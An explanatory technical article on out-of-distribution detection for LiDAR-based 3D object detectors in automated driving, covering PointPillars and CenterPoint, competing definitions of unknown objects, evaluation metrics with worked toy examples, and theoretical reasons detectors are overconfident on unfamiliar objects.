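# Out-of-distribution detection for LiDAR-based 3D object detection in automated driving

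## How a LiDAR object detector works and how its errors on unknown objects are measured

Automated vehicles find the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around them partly with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby surfaces. A neural network, the base detector, draws a 3D box around each object in the scan and assigns it one of a few classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to identify boxes drawn around objects outside these classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) shows two examples from PointPillars, a popular detector, which labelled a bike rack as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86 and a signboard as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74. A vehicle that acts on such an error may brake hard or swerve unnecessarily.

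Unknown objects are of several types, and researchers do not all define them the same way. For now, an unknown object is anything in a bounding box that does not belong to the classes the detector learned to report.

### What the scanner records

A spinning LiDAR sends out laser pulses in a fan of beams and detects their reflections. Each reflection becomes a point with coordinates x, y and z and an intensity (or reflectance), which measures how strongly the surface returned the light. One full turn gives a scan, also called a point cloud, which is an unordered list of points. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues describe a typical instrument in *Vision meets Robotics*. It has 64 beams, makes ten turns a second and records about 120,000 points per turn.

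The pulses leave at fixed angles, so the points thin out quickly with distance. The scanner used by Geiger and colleagues resolves 0.09 degrees horizontally and spreads its 64 beams over 26.8 degrees vertically. If the beams were evenly spaced, it would record roughly 900 points on a person 0.6 m wide and 1.73 m tall at 10 m, and about 35 at 50 m. Real counts vary a lot with the sensor and the object's size. In *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a driving dataset collected with a 32-beam scanner, labelled objects contain up to 12,000 points at 3 m and up to 100 at 80 m.

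A LiDAR scan contains no points from behind a surface that blocks the light, so the sensor typically captures only one side of a van. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, list this incompleteness, along with sparsity and uneven density, among the reasons the boundary between known and unknown is harder to draw in 3D data than in images. For example, a distant pedestrian and a distant signpost may each appear as a vertical clump of a few dozen points.

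### From points to boxes in PointPillars

A convolutional network needs input on a regular grid, which a point cloud lacks. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) therefore divides the ground into a grid of 0.16 m cells and groups all points above each cell, whatever their height, into one column, or pillar. In a scan from a 64-beam scanner, 6,000 to 9,000 pillars contain points and about 97% of all pillars are empty.

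Every point in a pillar then receives five more numbers: its distance along each axis from the mean of the pillar's points, and its horizontal offset (x and y) from the pillar's centre. A small network turns the resulting nine numbers into 64 features per point, and for each feature the method keeps only the largest value in the pillar. This gives one vector of 64 numbers per pillar, however many points it holds. If a pillar holds more than a hundred points, the method uses a random hundred of them. It then places each vector at its pillar's position on the grid, which produces an image seen from above, with 64 channels instead of a photograph's three.

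The network then processes this pseudo-image like an ordinary image, using two-dimensional convolutions, which combine each cell with its neighbours. It applies them at three scales and stacks the results into a feature map, a grid with 384 numbers in each cell. The detection head places anchor boxes on this map, which are templates of fixed size in two orientations 90 degrees apart. The pedestrian template measures 0.6 by 0.8 m and is 1.73 m high. For each anchor, the network predicts how to shift, resize and rotate the template to fit an object, and the probability that an object of the class is present.

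During training, an anchor counts as a pedestrian if its overlap with a labelled pedestrian, as a share of the two boxes' combined area, exceeds 0.5, or if no other anchor overlaps that pedestrian better. Other anchors count as background if their overlap is below 0.35, and those in between are left out of training. Since neighbouring anchors tend to respond to the same object, the detector's last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the best-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it too much. The whole detection process takes about 16 milliseconds on a desktop computer.

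The bike rack is not an unusual case. Seen from above, a pedestrian template covers about four pillars by five, and plenty of street furniture has a similar footprint and height. Lang and colleagues reported in the original PointPillars paper that the detector easily confused pedestrians with poles and tree trunks, and in one of their examples it labeled a pedestrian next to a table as a cyclist. Pedestrians were the weakest class overall. Average precision summarizes how many reported boxes are right and how many real objects the detector finds. PointPillars scored 43.5 for pedestrians and 75.0 for cars at the middle difficulty level of the 3D benchmark.

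### Heatmaps in CenterPoint

Many of the later experiments use a different base detector, CenterPoint, which Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl (2020) introduced in *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* to remove the need for anchors. Much as before, the first half of the detector sorts the points into pillars or voxels (small boxes that divide the height as well as the ground) and computes a feature map seen from above. The second half predicts one heatmap per class, a grid of values between 0 and 1. During training, the target heatmap has a smooth bump at the centre of each labelled object of that class and falls to zero away from it.

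The method treats each cell whose value is higher than those of all eight neighbours as a detection, and uses that value as the confidence. Further outputs at the same cell give the size, height above the ground, heading and velocity. Training sets targets for these box outputs only at the centres of labelled objects. They still produce a length and a width at a bike rack, although training never included a target for one.

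Dropping the templates helped most with pedestrians. With the same voxel-based first half, Yin and colleagues measured 62.7 for pedestrians with the centre-based head and 54.4 with the anchor-based one, on an accuracy score that accounts for heading. They also added an optional second stage that rescores and refines each box, but it did not improve results on the sparser data from 32-beam scanners.

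### Logits, scores and the background

*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2024) describes the output of such detectors in a common form. Each detection consists of a box defined by seven numbers (three for the centre, then length, width, height and the angle of rotation), a predicted class, and a logit for each of the K known classes. A logit is a raw number from the last layer. It can take any value, and a larger one means stronger support for the class.

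Two functions turn logits into scores between 0 and 1. The sigmoid treats each class separately:

sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of 0.86 corresponds to a logit of about 1.8. The softmax makes the classes compete, by dividing each exponential by the sum over all classes:

softmax_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Two made-up detections show why the difference matters for unknown objects. Each logit in the second is 4 lower than the corresponding logit in the first.

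| Logits for car, pedestrian, cyclist | Pedestrian score, sigmoid | Pedestrian score, softmax over the three | Pedestrian score, softmax with a background logit of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| −5, −2, −4 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

In the second row, the input doesn't look much like any of the three classes, so the sigmoid score is low. The plain softmax gives 0.84 in both rows because it depends only on the differences between logits. Adding a fourth logit for "none of these" fixes this if the network has learned to raise that logit for inputs outside the three classes.

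That fourth option is the background class, which covers everything the detector learns to ignore. A detector with sigmoid scores needs no separate background output, because background is wherever all the class scores are low. In either design, training treats every unlabelled wall, bush and rack in the scans as background. Unlike an ordinary image classifier, a detector therefore learns to reject some objects during training, which makes it less obvious what should count as outside its training distribution.

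Studies use different scores, so "confidence" may refer to different quantities in different papers. Huang and colleagues changed the head of PointPillars from sigmoid to softmax and found that it detected objects about as well as before. Kösel and colleagues took CenterPoint's heatmaps before the sigmoid and joined them into one list of logits so that they could apply methods designed for classifiers.

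The detector discards every box whose score is below a confidence threshold. Huang and colleagues set theirs at 0.3, and the bike rack and the signboard both score well above it. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would remove both, but it would also remove every real pedestrian who is far away or half hidden and scores 0.6. An OOD method instead gives each remaining detection a second score, the OOD score, and compares it with a separate threshold.

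### The driving datasets

Four public datasets supply most of the scans in this field. Geiger and colleagues recorded KITTI around Karlsruhe with the 64-beam scanner described above. It has eight labelled classes, but its detection benchmark uses only cars, pedestrians and cyclists. nuScenes was recorded in Boston and Singapore with one 32-beam scanner and has 23 labelled classes, 10 of which are used in the detection task. The Waymo Open Dataset, which Waymo and Google introduced in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), holds 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded with a 64-beam scanner. Caesar and colleagues list four classes for it in their comparison. *Argoverse 2* (2023) succeeds an earlier Argoverse collection, for which they list 15 classes.

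The sensors are a practical obstacle. By the figures of Yin and colleagues, a nuScenes scan has about 30,000 points and a Waymo scan about 180,000. Scanners also differ in how their beams are arranged and in the intensity values they record. A researcher who wants unknown objects for a KITTI detector cannot simply run it on scans from another dataset, because everything in those scans would look unfamiliar, cars included. The class lists offer one way out. Kösel and colleagues list nine labelled nuScenes classes that the detection task leaves out, among them strollers, debris and bicycle racks, and these can serve as unknown objects with ready-made labels. (The other 14 labels merge into the 10 classes of the task, which for instance treats all types of pedestrian as one.)

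### Scoring a list of detections

Average precision is of little use for evaluating OOD detection because it counts a bike rack detected as a pedestrian as just another false positive. It does not measure whether an additional score could have flagged the object as unknown. Tests of OOD methods therefore start from the detections and measure how well a score separates known objects from unknown ones.

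To decide whether a detection counts as known or unknown, Kösel and colleagues match it on nuScenes to a labelled object whose centre, seen from above, lies less than 0.5 m away. The detection then takes on that object's status. The evaluation excludes all unmatched objects and detections. It therefore ignores unknown objects that the detector missed, as well as a signboard detected as a pedestrian if signboards are unlabelled. The metrics measure how well a method separates known from unknown objects among the matched detections, but not how safely the vehicle perceives the street overall.

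Here is a list of ten hits, seven on known objects and three on unknown ones. The scores for the bike rack and the signboard are real, and the rest are invented. The score being tested is the detector's own confidence, so a high value means the object looks normal.

| Object | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Car, near | 0.97 | known |
| Car, near | 0.95 | known |
| Pedestrian, near | 0.91 | known |
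| Cyclist | 0.88 | known |
| Bike rack | 0.86 | unknown |
| Car, half hidden | 0.79 | known |
| Signboard | 0.74 | unknown |
| Pedestrian, far | 0.66 | known |
| Stroller | 0.52 | unknown |
| Pedestrian, very far | 0.41 | known |

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen known object scores as more normal than a randomly chosen unknown one. Seven known and three unknown objects make 21 pairs. Four known objects score above the bike rack, five above the signboard and six above the stroller, so 15 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 15/21, or 71%. Guessing gives 50%. The name comes from an equivalent calculation. As a threshold moves down the list, the share of known objects accepted is plotted against the share of unknown objects accepted, and the AUROC is the area under that curve.

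A vehicle has to use one threshold, but AUROC averages over all of them. **FPR-95**, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of unknown objects accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known objects. "Positive" means "known" here, so a false positive is an unknown object accepted as known, and a lower FPR-95 is better. With only seven known objects, accepting at least 95% means accepting all seven. This requires a threshold of 0.41, which also accepts all three unknown objects, so FPR-95 is 100%. If rejecting the very distant pedestrian were acceptable, the threshold could rise to 0.66. It would then accept six of the seven known objects and reject the stroller, giving a false positive rate of two in three.

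One faint pedestrian makes the difference between a false-positive rate of 67% and one of 100%. In a test with thousands of objects, no single object has that much effect, but FPR-95 still depends on the lowest-scoring few per cent of known objects. In LiDAR, many of these are likely to be distant or hidden objects with few points. Two methods can therefore have nearly the same AUROC but very different FPR-95.

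A threshold that accepts 95% of known objects can still reject more than one real road user per frame. A labelled nuScenes frame contains on average 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles. If the base detector found all 27, the threshold would declare about 1.35 of them unknown.

### Why the share of unknown objects changes two of the metrics

The remaining two metrics use precision and recall. To find unknown objects, objects are flagged in order of their scores, starting with the least normal. At each point, precision is the share of flagged objects that are unknown, and recall is the share of all unknown objects flagged so far. **AUPR-E** (E for "error") is the area under the curve of precision against recall. **AUPR-S** (S for "success") is the same area when the targets are known objects and flagging starts with the most normal score.

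In the toy list, the stroller is the second object from the bottom, so precision at that point is 1/2. The signboard is fourth, giving 2/4, and the bike rack is sixth, giving 3/6. The average of these three values is an AUPR-E of 50%. Counting from the top, precision is 1 for the first four objects, which are all known, and then falls gradually to 7/10 at the end of the list. The resulting AUPR-S is 90%.

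If the test instead contains ten copies of each known object and the same three unknown ones, the method is no better or worse. AUROC stays at 71% and FPR-95 at 100%, because both are calculated from shares within each group. But ten very distant pedestrians now rank ahead of the stroller, so precision is 1/11 at the stroller, 2/22 at the signboard and 3/33 at the bike rack. AUPR-E therefore falls from 50% to 9%, while AUPR-S rises from 90% to about 99%.

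This follows from the baselines, which are the scores a method gets by ordering the detections at random. In a random order, any stretch of the list contains roughly the same proportion of unknown objects as the whole test set. Precision therefore stays near that proportion at every level of recall, and so does the area under the curve. The baseline for AUPR-E is thus roughly the share of unknown objects, 30% in the first toy list and 4% in the second. Likewise, the baseline for AUPR-S is roughly the share of known objects, so when 98% of a test set is known, random scores give an AUPR-S of about 98%.

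The nuScenes test of Kösel and colleagues is close to that situation. Its validation scenes contain 4,513 labelled unknown objects. The paper gives a total of 204,528 known objects, but its class counts add up to 187,528. With either total, the unknown share is a little over 2%. The baseline depends on the unknown share among the hits, which the paper does not report. That share is probably lower, since a detector that never trained on strollers or debris will tend to miss more of them. Across the seven methods compared, AUPR-S ranges only from 99.25% to 99.79%, so a reader could think all seven are excellent. AUPR-E ranges from 2.98% to 24.68%. An AUPR-E of 25% is more than ten times what guessing would score here, though it would be poor in a test with equal numbers of known and unknown objects, where guessing would score 50%.

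## What counts as out of distribution for an object detector

For an image classifier, an input is usually considered out of distribution if it belongs to none of the classes in the training data. Huang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Any image without a handwritten digit is out of distribution for that classifier.

Under the same rule, no object is out of distribution for a LiDAR detector, because every possible object is either foreground or background and the training data include both. Even a bike rack that the detector reports as a pedestrian counts as in distribution.

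### Eight types of object

Huang and colleagues distinguish what exists in the world from what the training data contain. They assume a true distribution of foreground objects, which the detector should report, and a true distribution of background objects, which it should ignore. The training data represent only part of each. For instance, a dataset recorded only in Europe lacks objects that are not sold there.

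The detector learns a decision boundary between foreground and background from these data. The boundary is imperfect, partly because some foreground and background objects are inherently hard to tell apart and partly because the training data differ from the real world. As a result, the detector reports some background objects as foreground and misses some foreground objects.

Three yes-or-no questions sort all objects into eight types. The examples for types 3 to 7 come from Huang and colleagues, and those for types 1, 2 and 8 are illustrative.

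| Type | Foreground or background | Represented in training | Detected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreground | Yes | Yes | An ordinary car, reported as a car |
| 2 | Foreground | Yes | No | An ordinary pedestrian, missed |
| 3 | Foreground | No | Yes | A cyclist with a dog on his back, reported as a cyclist |
| 4 | Foreground | No | No | A person in a costume, missed |
| 5 | Background | Yes | Yes | A common traffic cone, reported as a pedestrian |
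| 6 | Background | Yes | No | A common bush, ignored |
| 7 | Background | No | Yes | An uncommon bike rack, reported as a person |
| 8 | Background | No | No | An unusual sculpture, ignored |

Types 3 to 8 count as out of distribution because Huang and colleagues compare objects only with the foreground training distribution. They do this because a detector's job is to find foreground objects, and it doesn't localize background ones. A traffic cone that a detector reports as a pedestrian is therefore out of distribution, even if the detector saw thousands of cones as background during training. The scheme doesn't treat an object of one foreground class as out of distribution for another, so a car reported as a pedestrian doesn't count.

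The question about training is the hardest to answer in practice. For background objects the answer makes no difference, since types 5 and 7 are both out of distribution. For foreground objects, only the answer separates type 1 from type 3, and class labels don't provide it. A cyclist with a dog on his back has the same label as any other cyclist, so someone has to decide how unusual a cyclist must be to count as out of distribution. Huang and colleagues left it to future work to find such objects and insert them into scans.

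### Objects without a box

An OOD score can only be computed for a box, and the detector produces one only in types 3, 5 and 7, so Huang and colleagues limit their study to these. They leave type 4 to separate research on missed objects. They also exclude types 6 and 8 because, they argue, an ignored background object doesn't affect the rest of the system, though finding such objects could still help with data collection.

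Leaving out type 4 is a serious limitation. A bike rack reported as a pedestrian may make the vehicle brake unnecessarily, but if the detector misses a person in a costume, the vehicle may not brake at all, even with a perfect OOD score for types 3, 5 and 7.

Detectors also miss many objects. *HD-OOD3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2024) reports that, with its settings, CenterPoint produced a matching detection for 45.0% of known labelled objects on nuScenes but only 12.9% of unknown ones. A method that scores detections would therefore have no matching detection to score for about seven in eight unknown objects.

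Types 6 and 8 are not always harmless either, because "background" only means that an object is not on the class list. In *ALOOD*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) point out that a detector trained without animals may give a deer the wrong class or miss it. The eight-way scheme counts a missed deer as a background object that the detector ignored, like the sculpture. The motorcycles and excavators that Huang and colleagues took from the Waymo dataset also count as background, because their KITTI detector had only three classes.

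### Withheld classes and false detections

Kösel and colleagues define an unknown object as one that the detector should report but assigns to a known class. They remove every training scene that contains one of their nine unknown nuScenes classes, such as strollers, so the detector never learns to treat these objects as background. This makes the classifier's definition usable again, because the unknown classes are absent from the training data.

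The drawback is that what can count as unknown now depends on the dataset's label list. In one of their nuScenes scenes, CenterPoint detects a stroller as a bicycle and several pedestrians, and a nearby signboard as a pedestrian. Their OOD method flags both objects, but the evaluation counts only the stroller as unknown because signboards are not on either class list. In the Argoverse 2 tests of Soum-Fontez and colleagues, however, signs are a known class.

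*LS-VOS* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different error, the false or "ghost" detection, in which the detector reports an object of interest where there is none. One example is roadside vegetation reported as a pedestrian. The method adds an output trained on false detections and artificial outlier features to recognize such errors.

In their tests, a detection is out of distribution if its overlap with the labelled boxes is below 0.7 for vehicles or 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. This definition also includes badly placed boxes around ordinary objects. For example, if a box of exactly the right size for a 4 m long car sits 0.75 m too far forward, the overlap is 3.25/4.75, or 0.68, and the detection counts as out of distribution. For a pedestrian box 0.6 m wide, a sideways error of just over 0.2 m is enough.

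### An extra class for unknown objects

A detector could also report unknown objects as a class of their own. *Open-set 3D Object Detection* (Cen, Yun and colleagues, 2021) requires the detector to label such an object "unknown" and draw a box that fits it. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary detector reports a golf cart as two pedestrians and a cyclist. Changing the three labels to "unknown" would not be enough, because the detector would still report three small objects instead of one large one.

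The MLUC method first changes how the detector classifies objects. Each known class gets a fixed point, or prototype, in a space with one dimension per class. With three classes, the prototypes are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Training moves each object's feature vector towards the prototype of its class and away from the others.

Cen and colleagues expect unknown objects to end up near the middle of this space, where the sum of the distances to all prototypes is smallest. A vector on the first prototype is at distances 0, 4.2 and 4.2 from the three prototypes, while the point (1, 1, 1) is 2.4 from each. MLUC therefore treats a box with a small sum as a possible unknown object. Training includes no labelled unknown objects, so nothing guarantees that they will end up in the middle.

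In the second step, MLUC replaces each suspicious box with a new one. It picks a random point inside the suspicious box, collects neighbouring points that seem to belong to the same object, up to 4 or 5 m away depending on the dataset, and draws a tight box around them. Where several of the new boxes overlap, it gives priority to the larger one.

Cen and colleagues tested this on KITTI, with vans and trucks as unknown classes, and on UDI, their dataset from an industrial park, with golf carts and forklifts as unknown. The table gives average precision. The last column is for a detector trained with labels for the unknown classes.

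| Dataset | Known classes, ordinary detector | Known classes, MLUC | Unknown objects, MLUC | Unknown objects, trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDI | 78.9 | 79.4 | 13.2 | 61.7 |
| KITTI | 70.5 | 66.8 | 9.7 | 80.6 |

Adding the extra class lowered accuracy on the known classes by 3.7 points on KITTI but did not lower it on UDI. Results for unknown objects were poor on both datasets, even though a box only needed an overlap of 0.1 to count as correct. Accuracy on the known classes also fell as Cen and colleagues moved the threshold to detect more unknown objects, and they kept only settings where the loss stayed below 10%.

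Soum-Fontez and colleagues say they use an OOD score instead of an extra class because of this loss of accuracy. A score also preserves the detector's predicted class, which later parts of the driving system may need.

A further problem with an "unknown" class is that "any unknown object" doesn't specify what a detector should report and what it should ignore. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani, 2022) describes this problem for camera images, asking, for example, whether a car's tyres are objects. The same problem appeared in LiDAR data when Cen and colleagues ran an earlier method for comparison and it reported trees and walls as unknown objects.

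Hosoya and colleagues propose detecting only unknown members of a known super-class, such as new species in an app that recognizes animals. *Open-set object detection* (2024) extends this to several super-classes and counts any detection outside them as false. Automated driving is one intended use. Golf carts, forklifts, vans and trucks fit easily under "vehicle". It is less clear whether a stroller does, and Hosoya and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of super-class is arbitrary.

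### Judging danger instead of class

Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, drop the object's class altogether. Their detector labels every object as harmful or harmless, depending on whether it lies in a danger zone ahead of the vehicle. The length of the zone in metres is

depth = 2 × speed (in m/s) + minimum safe distance

The zone extends 10 m beyond the minimum safe distance at 5 m/s and 30 m beyond it at 15 m/s. It turns with the steering angle. An object is harmful if enough of its base lies inside the zone. The detector receives a camera image, a LiDAR scan, the speed and the steering angle, and learns the rule from labelled examples without being given the zone.

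Taha and colleagues tested the detector only in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 11 types of object absent from training, including a hay bale, a mailbox and a shopping bag. Mean average precision for these objects was 0.65 for the harmful class and 0.35 for the harmless class when every unmatched box counted as an error, and 0.71 and 0.73 when unmatched boxes were excluded. The training data contained more than 120,000 labels for static objects, so the detector was trained to draw boxes around things that a KITTI detector learns to ignore. That may explain much of its success with new objects.

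The danger rule is crude. It gives a hay bale the same label as a shopping bag in the same place, and it labels a child about to step off the kerb harmless until the zone reaches them. Taha and colleagues describe the rule as a proof of concept and accept that harm also depends on what the object is. The difficult part of applying it is getting a box around the object. Once the vehicle has one, it can calculate from its own speed and steering angle whether the box overlaps the zone, without a neural network.

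### A stroller and a costumed pedestrian under each definition

Suppose a detector reports a stroller as a bicycle. It also reports one costumed pedestrian correctly and misses another. The definitions give these verdicts:

| Definition | Stroller reported as a bicycle | Costumed pedestrian, reported | Costumed pedestrian, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class absent from training, with background as a class | Known | Known | Known |
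| Outside the foreground training distribution | Unknown, type 5 or 7 | Unknown, type 3 | Unknown, type 4, but no box to score |
| Class withheld from training | Unknown | Known | Not evaluated |
| False detection | Out of distribution | Normal if the box fits | Not evaluated |
| Extra "unknown" class | Unknown, and needs a new box | Pedestrian | Missed pedestrian |
| Danger zone | Depends on position | Depends on position | Depends on position, but no box to label |

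Most of the definitions flag the stroller, but they imply different responses. Under the false-detection definition, an unlabelled stroller belongs in the same category as a bush reported as a pedestrian. A vehicle can safely delete the bush from its list of objects, but not the stroller, which may have a child in it. Under the withheld-class definition, the detector should report the object, so deleting its box would be wrong.

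The costumed pedestrian whom the detector reports correctly is out of distribution only in the scheme of Huang and colleagues.

### Whether to flag an unusual cyclist

Whether it helps to flag the cyclist with a dog on his back depends on what the vehicle does next. If it deletes flagged detections, it loses a cyclist the detector had found, which is as bad as a type 4 miss. If it changes the label to "unknown", it keeps the object but loses the information that the object will probably move like a cyclist. Keeping the label and adding a warning avoids both problems. The vehicle could then leave more room, or store the scan for engineers to use in retraining the detector.

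Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that safety monitors should be tested on whether they discard wrong predictions, which is their purpose, rather than on whether they recognize unusual inputs. In their experiments, OOD detection results did not show which monitor was best at catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) applies the same standard to classifiers, where a good monitor accepts every correct prediction and rejects every wrong one, however unusual the input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers vision-based aircraft landing, calls OOD detection a rough proxy for errors at best, since a model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones.

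By this standard, a monitor should accept the unusual cyclist and reject the cone and the bike rack. It should also reject a car reported as a pedestrian, which the eight-way scheme doesn't count as out of distribution. Whether an object resembles the training data no longer matters, and the task becomes similar to the false-detection problem of Piroli and colleagues.

Flagging type 3 could still provide a useful early warning, because a detector that recognizes an unusual cyclist in one scan may miss him in the next. Supporting this argument would require evidence that detectors fail more often on unusual road users they have already found than on ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

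Kösel and colleagues report a similar case, in which their method flagged a mail delivery truck as unknown. This is an error under their benchmark because trucks are a known class, but they defend the flag because the vehicle looks different from other trucks. In the eight-way scheme, it could be a correctly flagged type 3 object. The same OOD score would then raise a method's AUROC under that scheme and lower it under the benchmark's definition.

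## Mathematical arguments for why detectors are confident about unknown objects

Several mathematical arguments suggest that neural networks will often be confident about inputs unlike their training data, so a confidence of 0.86 for a bike rack may not be a fault of just one detector. Some of these arguments, however, concern inputs extremely far from the training data, and a bike rack at the kerb is not that far away.

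### Softmax and the missing penalty

A softmax over the known classes produces scores that sum to 1, so with three classes the highest score is at least 1/3 for any input. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out that a softmax by construction cannot return "none of the known classes". Discarding inputs whose highest score falls below a threshold only works if unknown objects happen to produce nearly equal logits.

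Nothing in the training makes detectors give unknown objects low scores. The usual training loss for a labelled example is −ln(p), where p is the score of the correct class. If a pedestrian's logit is 2 above that of the only other class, p is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Raising the gap to 5 gives a p of 0.993 and a loss of 0.007, so training keeps widening the gaps at labelled examples. The total loss is a sum over only the training examples, so two networks could have exactly the same loss while one gives an object outside those examples, such as a bike rack, a score of 0.34 and the other gives it 0.99.

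This proves that training allows high confidence on unknown objects, but not that training causes it. The argument is also weaker for a detector than for a classifier, because the detector's training scans are full of background, where the loss penalizes a high pedestrian score. The penalty is absent only for shapes missing from the training scans. If the detector saw thousands of traffic cones in training, the argument doesn't explain why it reports one as a pedestrian.

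It is also unclear how far the argument applies to the 0.86 score, because Huang and colleagues do not say whether it came from the original sigmoid head of PointPillars or from their softmax version.

### The theorem about ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result. It concerns networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Most image networks use it or a close relative. The convolutions and fully connected layers around it only multiply, add and shift numbers. As long as the same units stay above zero, the whole network is therefore a linear function with an offset:

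f(x) = Vx + a

Here x is the input, V has one row per class, and a has one number per class. V and a change when a unit switches on or off, so the input space splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a.

Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α, which moves it outwards along a straight ray. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it, so a ray that has left a region cannot come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one in which it stays forever. From then on, the logit of class k is

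f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k is the row of V for that class. The class with the largest v_k · x gains on all the others at a constant rate, while the offsets a_k stay the same. Softmax scores depend only on the gaps between logits, so the score of this class approaches 1.

In the made-up example below, the pedestrian logit increases by 2 relative to the car logit for each unit of α. In the last two columns, the car logit also starts 4 higher than the pedestrian logit.

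| Scaling factor α | Gap | Pedestrian score | Gap with offset | Pedestrian score with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.99995 | 6 | 0.998 |

The offset changes the prediction at first but only delays the outcome.

The theorem holds for almost any direction, except those in which two classes tie for the fastest growth. It also requires that no region's V has two identical rows, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. Dividing all logits by a constant called the temperature, a common correction for overconfidence, does not help. With a temperature of 10 and no offset, the input has to go ten times as far to reach the same score.

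Hein and colleagues also tested the effect on images of random noise, measuring the smallest scaling factor at which a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

Some other types of network, such as radial basis function networks, avoid the problem. Each logit in these networks is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the training examples, these functions are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues left open how to obtain a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks.

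### Why the theorem does not explain the bike rack

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues note, it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. When they clipped the scaled noise back to valid pixel values, the CIFAR-10 classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. This noise looks nothing like a photograph, however. LiDAR scans also have limited range and intensity values, and the bike rack stands at an ordinary distance and has an ordinary height, so it is not far out along any ray.

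A detector's design further weakens the link between the proof and confident detections of unknown objects. Scaling the coordinates of a scan moves points into different pillars, so the output of PointPillars changes discontinuously. The proof therefore covers only the part of the network after the pseudo-image. Even there, the class whose score approaches 1 may be the background. With a sigmoid head, scaling up the pseudo-image could lower all the logits, and the detector would then report nothing.

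An experiment in the same paper shows why distance matters so much. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and trained the classifier to score all classes equally on them, even when the images were changed slightly to raise its confidence. The table shows the CIFAR-10 classifier's average highest class score with and without this training. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 0.1.

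| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, known classes | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Similar photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.764 |

The extra training removed the confidence on noise and much of it on house numbers, but made almost no difference on the similar photographs in CIFAR-100, where FPR-95 went from 71.5% to 71.1%. A bike rack in a street scan is much more like a CIFAR-100 photograph than like noise, so fixing the problem described in the theorem would probably leave the bike rack's confidence score at 0.86.

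### The familiarity hypothesis

The familiarity hypothesis fits the bike rack better. According to this hypothesis, a network detects an unknown object mainly because learned features are missing, and hardly at all because something new is present. Training produces features that help to recognize the known classes. If an unknown object has most of a pedestrian's features, its pedestrian logit will be high, and whatever makes it different may not affect the score.

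Suppose a detector computes its pedestrian logit as a weighted sum of a few features. The features and weights in this example are invented, and those of a real network are rarely this easy to name.

| Feature | Weight | Person nearby | Bike rack | Person far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin upright cluster of points | 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Height of a person | 1.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Footprint of a person | 1.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
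| Outline of legs and shoulders | 1.6 | Yes | No | No |
| Parallel metal bars | 0 | No | Yes | No |
| Logit, after an offset of −4 | | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Sigmoid score | | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

A bike rack gets a lower pedestrian score because it has no legs or shoulders, but its metal bars don't lower the score further. The detector can tell pedestrians from cars without a feature for bars, so their weight is zero. If bike racks were common in the training scans, the background examples could make that weight negative.

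In the same example, a real pedestrian far away scores lower than the bike rack because the scanner records too few points to show the familiar features. A familiarity score will therefore tend to flag distant and half-hidden road users as unknown. In image classifiers, blurring a known object likewise makes it harder to tell from an unknown one.

### Testing the hypothesis on LiDAR detections

If the hypothesis is right, a score taken from the class outputs should work better than one that uses every feature, since many features have nothing to do with the class in question. Huang and colleagues compared the highest softmax score with the Mahalanobis distance on foreign objects they had inserted into KITTI scans. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a detection's feature vector lies from the average of the nearest known class, allowing for how much the features normally vary. The softmax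 score had an AUROC of 90.0% and an FPR-95 of 34%, compared with 83.8% and 51% for the Mahalanobis distance.

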